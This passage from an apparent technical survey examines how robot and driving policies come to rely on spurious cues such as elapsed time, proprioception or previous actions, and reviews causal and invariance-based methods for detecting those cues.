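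One driving study measured how often cars got stuck by counting the episodes that timed out after the policy had applied no throttle for at least 8 seconds. The share of these episodes rose with the amount of training data. A version of the network that also had to predict the car's speed from the image did better, presumably because predicting speed encouraged it to use visual cues. In a new town with new weather, its success rate was 90% on empty streets and 24% in dense traffic, compared with 66% and 13% without speed prediction. Some cars still got stuck, though.

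A stationary car may also be waiting in traffic or reacting to an obstacle that isn't there, so the count doesn't prove that the speed reading is responsible. A more direct test would show the policy a clear road and a green light and vary only the speed reading. If the policy applied the throttle at a reading of 10 km/h but not at zero, the reading would be keeping the car stopped.

A policy can also lower its inertia count by driving recklessly. In *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021) point out that applying more throttle reduces inertia but makes collisions more likely. They therefore add the two failure rates together. They count a failure as inertia only if the car was almost stationary for at least 15 seconds before the timeout, so their inertia figures are not directly comparable with those of Codevilla and colleagues.

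### Pauses that a robot counts as work

Zhang and An (2026), in *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?*, tested policies that remember a whole episode. They used two simulated tasks in which the robot has to count. In PickXtimes, it puts a cube on a target one to five times, as instructed, then presses a button. In SwingXtimes, it swings the cube from one target to another up to three times, then presses a button. The scene looks much the same before the second repetition as before the third, so the current image is not enough to tell how many repetitions the robot has completed. The main policy, built on π0.5, stores 32 frames spaced evenly over the episode so far and labels each with its time step.

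The researchers made the robot hold still for 5 seconds twice in each episode, or roll its wrist back and forth for the same length of time. Neither interruption completed any part of the task. They then repeated the interruptions but kept the frames out of the robot's memory and stopped the time labels from advancing. The robot still paused or moved its wrist, but its memory contained no record of this. The table shows the number of successes in 50 episodes:

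| Interruption | PickXtimes | SwingXtimes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 44 |
| Pauses, recorded in memory | 16 | 10 |
| Pauses, hidden from memory | 45 | 47 |
| Wrist movements, recorded in memory | 16 | 10 |
| Wrist movements, hidden from memory | 46 | 45 |

Because hiding the pauses from memory helped, the failures must have come from the record of the pauses rather than from any disturbance to the arm or the cube. With recorded pauses, the robot pressed the button too early in all 34 failures in PickXtimes and in 36 of the 40 in SwingXtimes. None of the 69 episodes that required two or more repetitions succeeded.

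The pauses did not simply trigger the button. In another test, the robot paused only once, before finishing its first repetition in PickXtimes. It still succeeded in all 16 episodes that required one repetition, but in only 2 of the 34 that required more. Two shorter pauses of 1.5 seconds also reduced success, to 24 and 21 of 50, but two half-second pauses had little effect.

Fifty episodes is a small sample, and the results are not exactly repeatable. Two runs of one condition gave 24 and 16 successes, so Zhang and An treat differences of less than about 10 episodes with caution. The main effect is much larger than this. The researchers used the same 50 starting situations for each condition, and in PickXtimes the recorded pauses turned 31 successes into failures and no failures into successes. If pauses had no effect, a change in either direction would be equally likely, and the probability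 of all 31 going the same way would be

2 × (1/2)³¹ ≈ 1 in a billion.

### Testing the clock

The demonstrations suggest why a policy might treat elapsed time as a sign of progress. Zhang and An used elapsed time alone to guess how many repetitions the robot had completed, choosing the most common count at that time in other demonstrations. This was right 89% of the time in PickXtimes and 80% in SwingXtimes, compared with 47% and 42% for always guessing the most common count overall. In two sets of recordings in which people operated real robots, the same method was right 92% and 93% of the time for tasks with three regular repetitions. It was right 62% and 75% of the time on two sets of recordings that varied more.

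These correlations show only that the shortcut was available. To find out whether the policy used it, the researchers changed the time labels in its memory without interrupting the robot or altering any frames. They also separated the two parts of a recorded pause, its frames and the time that passes on the labels:

| Change to the memory | PickXtimes | SwingXtimes |
|---|---|---|
| Time labels multiplied by 1.5 | 18 | 37 |
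| Time labels multiplied by 0.5 | 24 | 20 |
| Pause frames hidden, but labels advance | 17 | 28 |
| Pause frames stored, but labels stop | 25 | 27 |

In PickXtimes, the faster clock caused only early presses. With the slower clock, the robot carried on too long in 23 of its 26 failures. Unfamiliar inputs would not obviously produce errors in opposite directions, and halving the labels keeps them within the range seen in training. The evidence for SwingXtimes is weaker because the drop from 44 to 37 with the faster clock could be due to chance.

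The researchers also set the labels so that the clock always showed the same total time. In PickXtimes, 12 episodes required three repetitions. With the clock fixed at 300 steps, about the time needed for two repetitions, the robot continued too long in all 12. With the clock fixed at 600 steps, enough for just over four, the robot pressed the button too early in all 12.

The policy might still have been counting the interruptions, whatever their length. To test this, the researchers used a retrained version of the policy and 15-second pauses, which are longer than a repetition. A policy that relies on elapsed time should press after at most one repetition, even if the task requires three or more. A policy that counts the pauses as one repetition should press one repetition early. In 34 of 36 early presses, the robot had completed at most one repetition. The researchers chose this comparison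 after an earlier criterion had failed to separate the explanations, so they repeated the test on new episodes with the comparison fixed in advance. All 29 early presses in the new episodes were consistent with reliance on elapsed time.

### Removing the clock

The last row of the earlier table suggests that the time labels are only part of the problem, because storing the pause frames reduced success even when the labels stopped. Zhang and An therefore trained another policy from scratch without time labels. It succeeded in 42 and 47 episodes without interruptions, but in only 21 and 14 with recorded pauses. Hiding the pauses brought the counts back up to 44 and 46.

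The reason is how the memory is filled. After 300 steps of work and 200 steps of pauses, about 40% of the evenly spaced frames come from the pauses, in practice 12 of the 32 in memory. When the researchers replaced those 12 with copies of the last frame before the first pause, the damage was about the same, so it did not depend on what the pause frames showed. When they instead used repeated frames of the robot working, without any pause, success stayed close to normal. They also inserted blocks of identical frames into the memory without pausing the robot. Two identical frames did no harm, but twelve reduced success to 24 and 23.

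Deleting a suspected input and retraining can leave the shortcut in place. The policy without time labels could still get information about elapsed time from the number of uneventful frames. A simple probe could estimate elapsed time accurately from the policy's memory, but this alone would not show that the policy used that information. It is still unknown which feature of those frames leads the policy to press early.

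Other types of memory were affected differently. These results are for PickXtimes, with 15-second pauses and 5-second wrist movements:

| What the memory stores | No interruption | Pauses | Wrist movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames at even time intervals | 47 | 16 | 16 |
| Parts of the image that change | 39 | 30 | 21 |
| Key frames for completed sub-goals | 38 | 39 | 38 |
| A text record of sub-goals | 46 | 48 | 47 |
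| Nothing | 18 | 19 | 20 |

A memory based on changes in the image mostly leaves out a pause, but rolling the wrist changes the wrist camera's image. Here, neither interruption affected the two policies that stored completed sub-goals, although both policies did much worse at counting in SwingXtimes.

The results for two independently developed policies are harder to explain. LTM-π stores a record of the motion between frames, so the researchers expected it to ignore pauses, but its successes in PickXtimes fell from 50 to 7. SimpleMemVLA stores every frame in a fixed time window, so they expected pauses to hurt its performance, but it still succeeded 47 times. Hiding a pause did not always restore performance either. In SwingXtimes, LTM-π succeeded in 50 episodes without pauses but only 31 with hidden ones. The researchers suspected that it failed because the arm's last movements before it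 came to rest were also hidden, but recording those movements hardly helped. The physical interruption or the gap in memory must account for some of LTM-π's failures.

Recorded and hidden pauses can also affect a policy differently when it isn't using the time, because recorded pauses can push information out of its memory. In RouteStick, another task in the same collection, the robot first receives a demonstration video, which shares the 32 places in memory with later frames. Long recorded pauses reduced success from 33 to 7 by pushing out information that the robot needed. Changing the time labels had almost no effect. When the researchers gave the video fewer places without pausing the robot, success fell to 4. When they protected the video's places during a pause, success was 32.

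### Changing the data or the memory

Adding pauses to the demonstrations should make elapsed time a less reliable guide to progress. Zhang and An tried this, but the retrained policy became worse at counting even without interruptions. In PickXtimes, pauses no longer lowered its success, but only because its success was already low. In SwingXtimes, it did no better with pauses than a policy retrained on demonstrations without pauses.

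Changing the memory worked better. A program searches for stretches in which the robot returns to an earlier position, the rest of the scene stays the same and the robot neither makes nor breaks contact with anything. It keeps one frame from each stretch and renumbers the others. This recovered at least half of the lost successes without retraining. In SwingXtimes, it also raised success from 13 to 43 when the interruption was a grasp at empty air.

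However, the program uses exact information from the simulator about forces and the robot's outline, and its rules closely match how the researchers designed the interruptions. It undid little of the damage from short, irregular stops. It can also discard a real repetition, because putting a cube down and returning to it may restore an earlier state of the scene. All these experiments took place in simulation, so they don't show how often real robots fail in this way.

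### Reliance on the robot's own position

A robot's measurements of its own body, called proprioception, can also provide a shortcut. They might include the gripper's position and how far it is open. If the robot always starts from the same place and its targets are in similar positions, these measurements may predict the next movement without the robot having to look for the target.

Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, compared policies with and without proprioception, the robot's measurements of its own body state. In a simulated task of moving an object from one place to another, the policy with only camera images succeeded in 91.8% of trials, compared with 78.4% for the policy with both inputs. To find out when the policy with both inputs went wrong, the researchers let the vision-only policy control an assembly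 task but replaced its actions for 10 steps with those the other policy chose from the same observations. This did little harm while the arm was moving steadily, but noticeable harm when the robot had to locate the base or fit the parts together.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the second policy makes too little use of its cameras when the movement has to change. This is plausible, but fitting parts together requires more precision than moving forwards, so any slightly worse policy might do more harm at that stage. Swapping in actions from another camera-only policy would be a useful control. The experiment also changes the policy instead of the body-state reading. Giving one policy a false gripper position with its images unchanged would measure its reliance on that reading more directly.

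Moving the objects outside their training positions gave mixed evidence. In a bin-picking task, success fell from 63% to 59% for the camera-only policy and from 49% to 32% for the policy with both inputs. But in a task that required threading one object through another, success fell more for the camera-only policy, from 44% to 32%, than for the policy with both inputs, from 33% to 28%.

*Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025) reports larger effects. On real robots, policies without body-state input succeeded in 85% of trials when the height changed and 64% when the horizontal position changed, compared with 0% and 6% for policies with that input. These results also depend on defining the robot's actions as movements relative to its current position and on giving it a full view of the task through two wide-angle wrist cameras. A robot that cannot see its own gripper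 may need body-state input.

A robot's starting pose may also influence which kind of action it chooses, a possibility that *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation* (2026) raises for humanoid robots. A tester could test this by starting the robot in several poses in front of the same scene. If it always used the hand that started higher, for example, it might be relying on a shortcut, but using that hand could be the right choice if it was also closer to the object.

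### When the past is a legitimate input

Body-state readings and past actions often contain information that a policy needs. Lu and colleagues retrained their policy, making smaller updates to the part of the network that processes body state whenever the movement was likely to change. In the threading task, the retrained policy succeeded in 53% of trials, against 44% for the camera-only policy and 33% for the original policy with camera and body-state inputs. The original and retrained policies received the same body-state input, so the problem was how the original had learned to use it. A policy may also need its previous action to keep its motion smooth, as Spencer and colleagues noted about driving.

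History can also reveal something that the expert knew but the recordings left out. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, give the example of airline prices. Staff set the profit margin using their knowledge of seasons and events, while changing operating costs, unknown to them at the time, also affect the price. Let h be the recorded history, m the part of the price that the staff intended and ε the effect of unexpected costs. A model trained to predict the price a from the history learns

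E[a | h] = E[m | h] + E[ε | h].

The first term is legitimate. If prices have been high because of a holiday, the history helps the model infer what the staff would do today. The second term is a bias, because high prices may also reflect recent fuel costs that the staff did not take into account. Changing the recorded prices in an experiment would show how much the model relies on them, but not how much of that reliance comes from each term. Shao and colleagues can separate the two only by assuming that the cost effects add to the intended price and that effects far enough apart in time are independent.

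In some tasks, the correct action depends on elapsed time. In StopCube, another task that Zhang and An used, the robot hovered above a button in 98 of 100 demonstrations, typically for about 200 steps, before pressing it. Speeding up the time labels reduced the policy's successes from 24 to 5 of 50, and slowing them down reduced successes to 6. Similar drops in PickXtimes were evidence of a shortcut, but in StopCube the policy was right to rely on the clock. A pause that doesn't affect the correct action in a counting task may change it in a timing task, and excluding the pause from memory would then remove information that the robot needs.

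## Statistical tests that search over sets of features

A tester can find out which features are relevant by testing many sets of features to see which explain the expert's actions or the reward. To find shortcuts and blind spots, the tester then compares these features with the ones the policy relies on.

### Invariant causal prediction

A driver should respond to the road in much the same way in every city, even if the traffic, weather and lighting differ. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, use this idea to look for the direct causes of a target, such as the driver's braking. The tester needs recordings from several environments but doesn't have to know how they differ. The main condition is that the differences don't change how the target responds to its direct causes. The method has four steps:

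1. Choose a set S of candidate features, which may be the empty set.
2. Test whether the target, given the features in S, has the same distribution in every environment.
3. Repeat the test for every other set.
4. Return only the features that belong to every set that passed.

In the linear version, a set passes if the data are consistent with one equation for all environments,

Y = γX_S + ε,

where Y is the target and X_S stands for the features in S. The coefficients γ must be the same everywhere, and so must the distribution of the error ε, which must also be independent of X_S.

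At the 5% significance level, the test rejects the true set of direct causes at most 5% of the time. Whenever the true set passes, every feature common to all the passing sets is a direct cause. Only the test of the true set has to be right, so the tester doesn't need a Bonferroni correction, even with a thousand sets.

Suppose a driver's braking A depends only on the distance X1 to the car ahead, scaled so that larger values call for harder braking. The recordings also contain the brightness X2 of a brake light, which follows the braking:

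A = X1 + N, X2 = A + M.

N and M are independent noise, and all the variables are normally distributed with mean zero. N always has variance 1. M has variance 1 in the first environment and 4 in the second, perhaps because sunlight makes the light harder to read. The distance has variance 1 in the first environment and 3 in the second.

If σ² is the variance of M, the best prediction of the braking from both features is

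(σ²X1 + X2) / (σ² + 1).

Regressing the braking on both the distance (X1) and the brake light (X2) gives 0.5X1 + 0.5X2 in the first environment and 0.8X1 + 0.2X2 in the second. The light's coefficient falls because the light is noisier in the second environment and so less informative. With enough data, the test therefore rejects this set. The light alone fails because its coefficient changes from 2/3 to 1/2, and the empty set fails because the variance of the braking rises from 2 to 4. Only the set containing just the distance passes, with a coefficient of 1 and an error variance of 1 in both environments, so the method correctly returns the distance.

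The result depends on what differs between the environments:

| What differs | Sets that pass | Features returned |
|---|---|---|
| Distance and noise in the light | {X1} | X1 |
| Only the noise in the light | Empty set, {X1} | None |
| Only the distance | {X1}, {X1, X2} | X1 |
| Nothing | All four | None |

If the noise in the light is the same in both environments, every set that contains X1 passes. If the distance also has the same distribution in both, the light alone and the empty set also pass, so the method returns nothing. It also returns nothing when only the noise differs, because the braking has the same distribution in both environments and the empty set passes.

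A feature that the method doesn't return may still be relevant, so the intersection is of limited use for finding shortcuts. A tester can learn more from the features that appear in none of the passing sets. The true set contains every direct cause, so if it passes, a feature that appears in no passing set is not a direct cause. This conclusion holds with the same 95% confidence. In the first two rows of the table, it rules out the brake light, even though the method returns nothing in the second row. In the third row, the light remains a possible cause. If no set passes, one of the assumptions is probably wrong. For example, the environments may contain different drivers who brake in different ways.

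To judge a particular policy, the tester still has to measure how much it relies on each feature. For example, cloning the driver with a linear regression on equal amounts of data from the first row's two environments gives a policy of approximately 0.71X1 + 0.29X2. Raising the light's brightness by one unit with the distance fixed increases the policy's braking by about 0.29, so the policy relies on a feature that the tests have ruled out.

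Real recordings are harder to test because Peters and colleagues assume that the observations in each environment are independent, and frames a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical. Treating 10,000 such frames as independent observations overstates the evidence, so the test may reject the true set.

### Testing the reward when a policy chose the actions

When reinforcement learning involves no expert, the tester has to use the reward as the target. The reward depends partly on the policy that was in control during the recordings, which can make a relevant feature look unstable. *Invariant Policy Learning* (Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem for contextual bandits. In each round of these tasks, a policy sees some features, chooses one action and receives a reward, and the action doesn't affect later rounds. The features and any hidden variables may differ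 between environments, but the way they and the action determine the reward stays the same.

One of their examples has two actions, two visible features and a hidden variable U. Action 0 adds U to the reward and action 1 subtracts it. The feature X2 affects the reward directly, whereas X1 is only a noisy sign of U:

X1 = γU + noise.

If γ is 1 in training, the policy learns to choose action 0 when X1 is positive, a rule that usually picks the wrong action in a new environment where γ is −1. When U and the noise are both standard normal and X2 affects both actions equally, following X1 earns 0.56 more per round in training than always choosing the same action, and 0.56 less in the new environment. X1 is a shortcut because intervening to change it would not affect the reward.

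For each set S, the null hypothesis is that

P(R | X_S) is the same in every observed environment,

where R is the reward obtained by a policy that uses only the features in S. The recordings usually come from a policy that used other features as well. Suppose the recorded policy chose action 0 with probability 0.8 when X1 was positive and 0.2 when it was negative. Its choices added an average of 0.34 to the reward in the first environment and subtracted 0.34 in the second, whatever the value of X2. A direct comparison would therefore reject the set containing only X2, although the effect of X2 was the same in both environments.

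Saengkyongam and colleagues correct for this by resampling the recordings with weights

w = (probability of the action under a policy that uses only S) / (probability under the recorded policy).

If the first of these policies flips a coin, a record with positive X1 and action 0 has weight 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and one with positive X1 and action 1 has weight 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. After resampling, both actions are equally common whatever the value of X1, and the set containing only X2 passes. This works only if the recorded policy sometimes chose each action in every situation. If a driver always brakes for pedestrians, there are no records of what happens when the driver doesn't brake, and reweighting can't supply them.

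The test's result extends to environments the tester hasn't seen under two assumptions. The first is a form of faithfulness, the assumption that every independence in the data reflects a missing causal path and not an accidental cancellation. Here it means that if the reward, given S, has the same distribution in all environments, the causal graph contains no path by which the environment could still affect the reward. The second is that a set that passes in the observed environments would pass in all others. The tester can't confirm this from the recordings, and it is unlikely to hold if the observed environments are too similar.

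If both assumptions hold and the tests identify the right sets, the best policy based on a passing set does at least as well in every environment as always choosing the same action. It also has the best worst-case performance of any policy under further conditions, one of which is that the unstable features carry no information about the hidden variables in some environments. If γ were always between 0.9 and 1, for example, X1 would be useful in every environment, and a policy that ignored it would earn less reward. A feature can therefore fail the invariance test and still be worth using in the environments where the policy will be deployed.

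Saengkyongam and colleagues also prove that these tests are unnecessary if the policy has access to every relevant variable, because ordinary training on enough combined data then gives the best policy. Spencer and colleagues make a similar point about behavioural cloning.

In 500 simulated repetitions of a similar example, the test usually accepted the set containing only X2. It accepted each of the other three sets less often as the number of observations rose from 1,000 to 81,000, so passing the test on a small dataset is weak evidence. More environments made the test more sensitive, even when the total amount of data stayed the same.

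The choice of statistical test also matters. Saengkyongam and colleagues predict the reward from S and compare the average ranks of the prediction errors across environments, but they note that other tests can detect more kinds of difference. Comparing average ranks would be almost useless in the brake-light example, where the errors are centred on zero in both environments and only their spread changes.

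The causal search may find little in real data, as it did when Saengkyongam and colleagues applied it to dosing of the blood thinner warfarin. Their dataset covers about 5,700 patients from 21 research groups, which they sorted into four environments as a substitute for continents. They kept the 10 features that best predicted the right dose, which left 1,024 possible sets. The search for causes of the reward returned no features, and they suggest that the features may have been too strongly correlated. They could conclude only that the patient's race, the gene VKORC1, or both affected the reward directly or indirectly.

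Policies based on the invariance tests performed about as well as ordinary ones on these data. The researchers then hid the two genetic features and added a misleading substitute whose relation to the genes differed between environments. The invariance method now did better than the ordinary methods in most environments, but in one of the four it failed to exclude the substitute, possibly because the three environments used for training were too similar for the test to detect the problem.

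### When only the benefit of an action is stable

Requiring the whole distribution of the reward to stay the same can be too strict. If one warehouse has a slippery floor that adds 10 seconds to every route, a robot's rewards will be lower there, but the best route is unchanged. Saengkyongam, Pfister and colleagues (2023), in *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, therefore test only the difference that an action makes. For an action t and a baseline action t₀, this is

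τ(x, t) = E[R | X_S = x, do(t)] − E[R | X_S = x, do(t₀)].

The set S is effect-invariant if τ is the same function in every environment.

In their first example, e is 1 in one environment and −1 in the other, T is 1 if the policy acts and 0 if it doesn't, and the reward is

R = 2e + X + U + T(1 + X) + noise.

The hidden variable U is positively correlated with X in one environment and negatively correlated in the other. When X = 1, acting raises the expected reward from 3.5 to 5.5 in the first environment and from −1.5 to 0.5 in the second. The reward levels are very different, but acting adds 2 in both. In a sample from this example, the test of full invariance rejected X (p = 0.01), while the test of effect-invariance did not (p = 0.64). A policy can safely use X to decide whether to act, despite the stricter test's result.

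The researchers applied both tests to HeartSteps, a 42-day trial of a phone app that sometimes suggested going for a walk. They treated each of 27 users as an environment and looked for features that predict how much a suggestion changes the number of steps in the next half hour. No set passed the test of full invariance. Five sets passed the weaker test, with p-values between 0.08 and 0.61. These sets used the time of day, the user's location and how much their step counts had varied over the past week. Every set that included the user's engagement with the app had a p-value close to zero.

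A policy that relied on app engagement would therefore be suspect with a new user, even if engagement predicted who responded to suggestions in the training data. The result doesn't identify which features are causes, because the five passing sets have no feature in common. One contains only the time of day and another only the variation in step counts. The passing sets are more useful for choosing a policy's inputs than for reconstructing the causal graph.

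An even weaker condition would require only that the best action stay the same. This is closest to what relevance means in control, since a feature can change the size of a benefit without changing which action is best. However, Saengkyongam and colleagues note that it isn't enough for their guarantees about new environments.

### Searching over feature masks

De Haan and colleagues look for the causes of an expert's actions by running candidate policies or questioning the expert. Their MountainCar recordings violate faithfulness, because even the true causes seem to add no information about the action once the previous moment is known. A goal that stays the same throughout an episode would cause the same problem.

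Training a separate policy for each of the 2^n sets of features would take too long, so de Haan and colleagues train one network for all of them. During training, a random mask G of zeros and ones hides some of the features, and the network receives both the masked features and the mask:

π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G).

The symbol ⊙ means that each feature is multiplied by its zero or one in the mask. The network needs the mask to distinguish a hidden feature from a real reading of zero. After training, each mask gives a different policy, and the researchers have two ways to choose among these policies.

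If testers can run the policies, they try one mask (a choice of which features the policy can use) per episode and record the return, which is the total reward. A linear regression then estimates how much each feature adds to or subtracts from the return, and masks with higher predicted returns become more likely to be tried in later episodes. At the end, the testers keep the features with positive weights. With 30 features, the regression estimates 30 weights and a constant instead of a separate return for each of about a billion masks.

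Take two features, the distance to the car ahead and the brake light, with these invented returns:

| | Light hidden | Light visible |
|---|---|---|
| **Distance hidden** | 0 | 2 |
| **Distance visible** | 10 | 4 |

The average return is 7 with the distance and 1 without it, so the distance has a weight of 6. The average is 3 with the light and 5 without it, so the light has a weight of −2 and the search drops it. If the policy with only the light had earned 8 instead of 2, the light's weight would have been 1, and the search would at first have favoured keeping it. Later episodes would mostly use masks that include the distance, where adding the light lowers the return, so the search might still drop the light.

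The other option is to ask the expert. The researchers collect situations that the masked policies reach, ask what the expert would do in those where the policies disagree most, and favour masks whose policies agree with the answers. When the light and the road imply different actions, the expert's answer is direct evidence about which one is relevant.

Both approaches found the true causes in MountainCar and Hopper, and they needed to run policies for only tens of episodes. Another imitation method that also learns by running its policy needed about 1,500 episodes to match the result in Hopper. DAgger, a standard method in which the expert labels the situations a learner reaches, needed hundreds of expert labels in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to reach similar rewards.

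For the Atari games, a second network first compressed each image to 30 or 50 numbers, which alone reduced performance somewhat. In Pong and UpNDown, the search by episode returns produced policies that performed as well as those trained on the same compressed images without the misleading digit. In Enduro, it partly recovered that performance. Asking the expert did not work in these games. De Haan and colleagues think agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for reward, perhaps because some disagreements reduce reward much more than others.

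To check the result in Pong, the researchers replaced the features that the search had rejected with random values and decoded the features back into images. The ball and paddles stayed the same, while the digit showing the previous action changed or became unreadable. This worked because the compressed features kept the digit mostly separate from the objects. They also mixed MountainCar's three inputs so that each feature combined causes with the previous action. The reward fell from −137 to −145 when they ran the policies and from −140 to −165 when they asked the expert.

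Like a closed-loop test score, a search by episode returns can't expose a shortcut that works throughout the environment where the policies run.

### Features that matter only in some states

The methods so far assume that a feature is either relevant throughout the task or not at all. In *ReCCoVER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) give the example of a system that decides which patients need urgent care. Arm pain often accompanies a heart attack, so the system may learn to rely on it. The system should ignore arm pain if the patient is having a heart attack, but not if the patient has injured an arm. Their method therefore tests a trained reinforcement learning agent separately in different states.

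The method starts with critical states, which are states that the agent values more highly than any state it could reach with its next action. These often mark the completion of a task or part of one. For each critical state, the method creates alternative environments by forcing one feature to a different value, for instance by removing the arm pain of a patient with a heart attack. Only unusual combinations are worth testing, so the method scores each resulting state by how rarely it has occurred in the agent's experience. A state that has occurred n times scores 1/√n, so 100 occurrences give a score of 0.1, and a state that has never occurred scores 1. The method keeps the states that score above a threshold.

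The original agent and agents that learned with some features hidden then each run for a fixed number of steps in every alternative environment. The agents with hidden features share a single masked network like de Haan and colleagues', but it is trained on rewards instead of an expert's actions. If the original agent receives much less reward than one of the others, the method reports a shortcut and outputs the other agent's features as a suggested replacement. A person then examines the environments to decide which part of the task the result applies to.

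An agent may fail in an altered environment because the change made the task harder or impossible. Comparing agents helps with this problem, because if another agent succeeds in the same environment with fewer features, the task must still be possible. The comparison is weaker evidence about why the original agent failed, since the other agent may have learned that part of the task better. Some differences between agents may also arise by chance, because there are many comparisons. With five features that can each take four values, there are up to 20 alternative environments and 32 sets of features, or up to 640 comparisons for a single critical state.

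The choice of critical states may also leave out some of the most dangerous situations. The definition selects states to which the agent assigns a high value, but an agent will usually assign a low value to a near-collision, which Gajcin and Dusparic mention as a case where mistakes have serious consequences. The definition also relies on the agent's own estimates, which can be misleading, as they were for the CoinRun agent's critic. Gajcin and Dusparic report that the method found harmful shortcuts and suggested other features in a taxi game and a simple traffic simulation, but these are much simpler than driving from camera images.

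### Varying the starting state

*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for identifying features to hide. The method doesn't need a reward, the causal graph or the expert's answers about particular situations, but it does need expert demonstrations from random starting states, which the tester has to set and record. A network then compresses the camera images into separate features, as in de Haan and colleagues' Atari experiments.

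The method assumes that the expert uses only features that reflect the underlying state of the system, such as the angle of a pole that the expert is balancing. If the expert uses an image feature, some state variable must affect the feature, and through it the expert's action. That state variable should therefore be statistically related to both. For each image feature, the method looks for a variable in the starting state that is related to

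- the image feature at the first step, and
- at least one of the expert's actions in the first H steps.

If no state variable meets both conditions, the method hides the feature from the policy. H is the longest time that the expert is expected to take to respond to a change. The statistical test uses only one pair of values from each demonstration, so it does not treat neighbouring frames as independent.

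The first step of a recording differs from later steps because no recorded states or actions come before it. At later steps, almost every feature is related to every other because almost all of them depend on earlier states and actions. Features can also be misleadingly related at the first step if the tester lets recordings begin naturally. For example, a car may start near a pedestrian with its brake light already on because the driver saw the pedestrian before the recording began. Placing the car at random breaks this connection, provided that the light doesn't depend on where the car is.

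The starting states also have to vary enough. If every demonstration began in the same state, no state variable would be related to anything, and the method would hide all the features, including the true causes. Pfrommer and colleagues therefore require starting states to be drawn at random from a distribution that covers every possible starting state.

Under their assumptions, including faithfulness and a causal graph that stays the same over time, they prove that with enough demonstrations the method will almost surely keep every feature that influences the expert. They also prove that randomising the starting state never stops the method from hiding a feature it would otherwise have correctly hidden, and that in some systems it lets the method hide more features.

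The method isn't guaranteed to remove every feature that the expert ignores. Suppose a robot's goal can be on the left or the right, and the floor is always blue for left and red for right. The floor colour and the expert's first movements are both related to the goal's position, so the method keeps the colour. It removes features that have no connection to the starting state, such as an indicator of the previous action, but not a cue that always accompanies a real cause.

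The experiments used indicators of this kind to show the expert's previous action. The indicator was a coloured square in CartPole, where the expert balances a pole on a moving cart, and the position of a red dot in Reacher, which involves a two-jointed arm. In CartPole, the method used three image features and correctly hid the one that represented the square. In both tasks, the resulting policy did much better than ordinary behavioural cloning. It came close to a policy trained with the indicator covered by hand in CartPole, but a gap remained in Reacher. Pfrommer and colleagues think the gap remained because the compressed features did not fully separate the dot from the arm and target.

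### Comparing the results with a policy

The methods differ in what they need and in what a tester can learn from them:

| Method | What the tester needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant causal prediction | Recordings of the target in several environments that differ enough | Features that are direct causes of the target, or none |
| Invariant policy learning | Recorded features, actions and rewards from several environments, and the probability of each recorded action | Sets of features that give stable rewards, and a policy based on one of them |
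| Effect-invariance | The same | Sets of features for which the benefit of each action is stable, and a policy based on one of them |
| Search over masks | Demonstrations, separate features, and either trial runs with a reward or an expert to question | One set of features and a policy that uses it |
| ReCCoVER | A trained agent, its value estimates, a reward, and a simulator in which features can be changed | States where a shortcut does harm, and other features to use there |
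| Random starting states | New demonstrations, known state variables and separate features | Features to hide from the policy |

ReCCoVER is the only one of these methods that tests the finished policy. With the others, the tester needs a separate experiment to check whether the policy relies on the features that the search excludes. The verdict is also only as reliable as the assumptions behind the search, which can fail in ways the next section describes. A later section reports how accurate an invariance test was on a driving benchmark.

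Policies that use camera images are harder to test this way because the search may use 30 compressed numbers while the policy receives the original pixels. De Haan and colleagues' check in Pong suggests that a tester could change one of the compressed numbers, turn the result back into an image and show it to the policy. As with other generated images, the tester would also need a control, in this case the same image compressed and reconstructed without the change.

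The compression may also remove the cue. If a policy steers by a faint mark on the floor that none of the 30 numbers represents, the search can't classify the mark as relevant or irrelevant, and changing the numbers won't reveal that the policy depends on it.

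## What invariance cannot settle without a causal graph

The searches in the previous section can fail because of small samples, similar environments or badly chosen features. But even with unlimited data and perfect tests, these searches could not identify a shortcut that agreed with a relevant feature in every recorded environment.

### Two worlds with the same recordings

Suppose a warehouse robot has to turn left or right at each junction. An arrow on the floor (U) and a lamp on the ceiling (V) each indicate a side, +1 for right and −1 for left. The two agree in every building where an expert has made recordings, so V = U there. The correct turn A follows the arrow in world 1 and the lamp in world 2. The expert always turns correctly.

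If both signals point right at a share p_e of the junctions in building e, then in both worlds

P_e(U = V = A = +1) = p_e,

P_e(U = V = A = −1) = 1 − p_e,

and no other combination occurs. The recordings therefore have the same distribution in both worlds, however many buildings there are. Any procedure that uses only the recordings must call the lamp a shortcut with the same probability q in each world. Its verdict is correct with probability q in world 1 and 1 − q in world 2, so in at least one of the worlds it does no better than a coin toss.

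In this case, the arrow alone, the lamp alone and the two together all pass invariant causal prediction's test. No feature is in all three sets, so the method returns no features, but it doesn't rule out the lamp either.

Experiments on the policy add information, but not the information that is missing. Suppose the tester makes the signals disagree and finds that the policy follows the lamp:

| Arrow | Lamp | Correct turn in world 1 | Correct turn in world 2 | Policy's turn |
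|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Left | Left | Left | Left | Left |
| Right | Left | Right | Left | Left |
| Left | Right | Left | Right | Right |

The policy is the same function in both worlds, so every experiment on it has the same result in both. The tester now knows that the policy relies on the lamp, which is a fault in world 1 but correct in world 2. To find out which world the robot is in, the tester must learn which turn is correct at a junction where the signals disagree. An expert could supply the answer, or the tester could let the robot try both turns and see which one earns the reward.

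If these two worlds are the only possibilities, one answer is enough. But the recordings also fit the rules "turn right if either signal points right" and "turn right only if both do", so the answer for one mixed junction may not settle the other. With five signals that always agree, there are 30 mixed combinations and 2^30 possible rules, more than a billion. But the tester can judge the policy on each edited input without knowing the true rule, as long as they know the correct action for that input.

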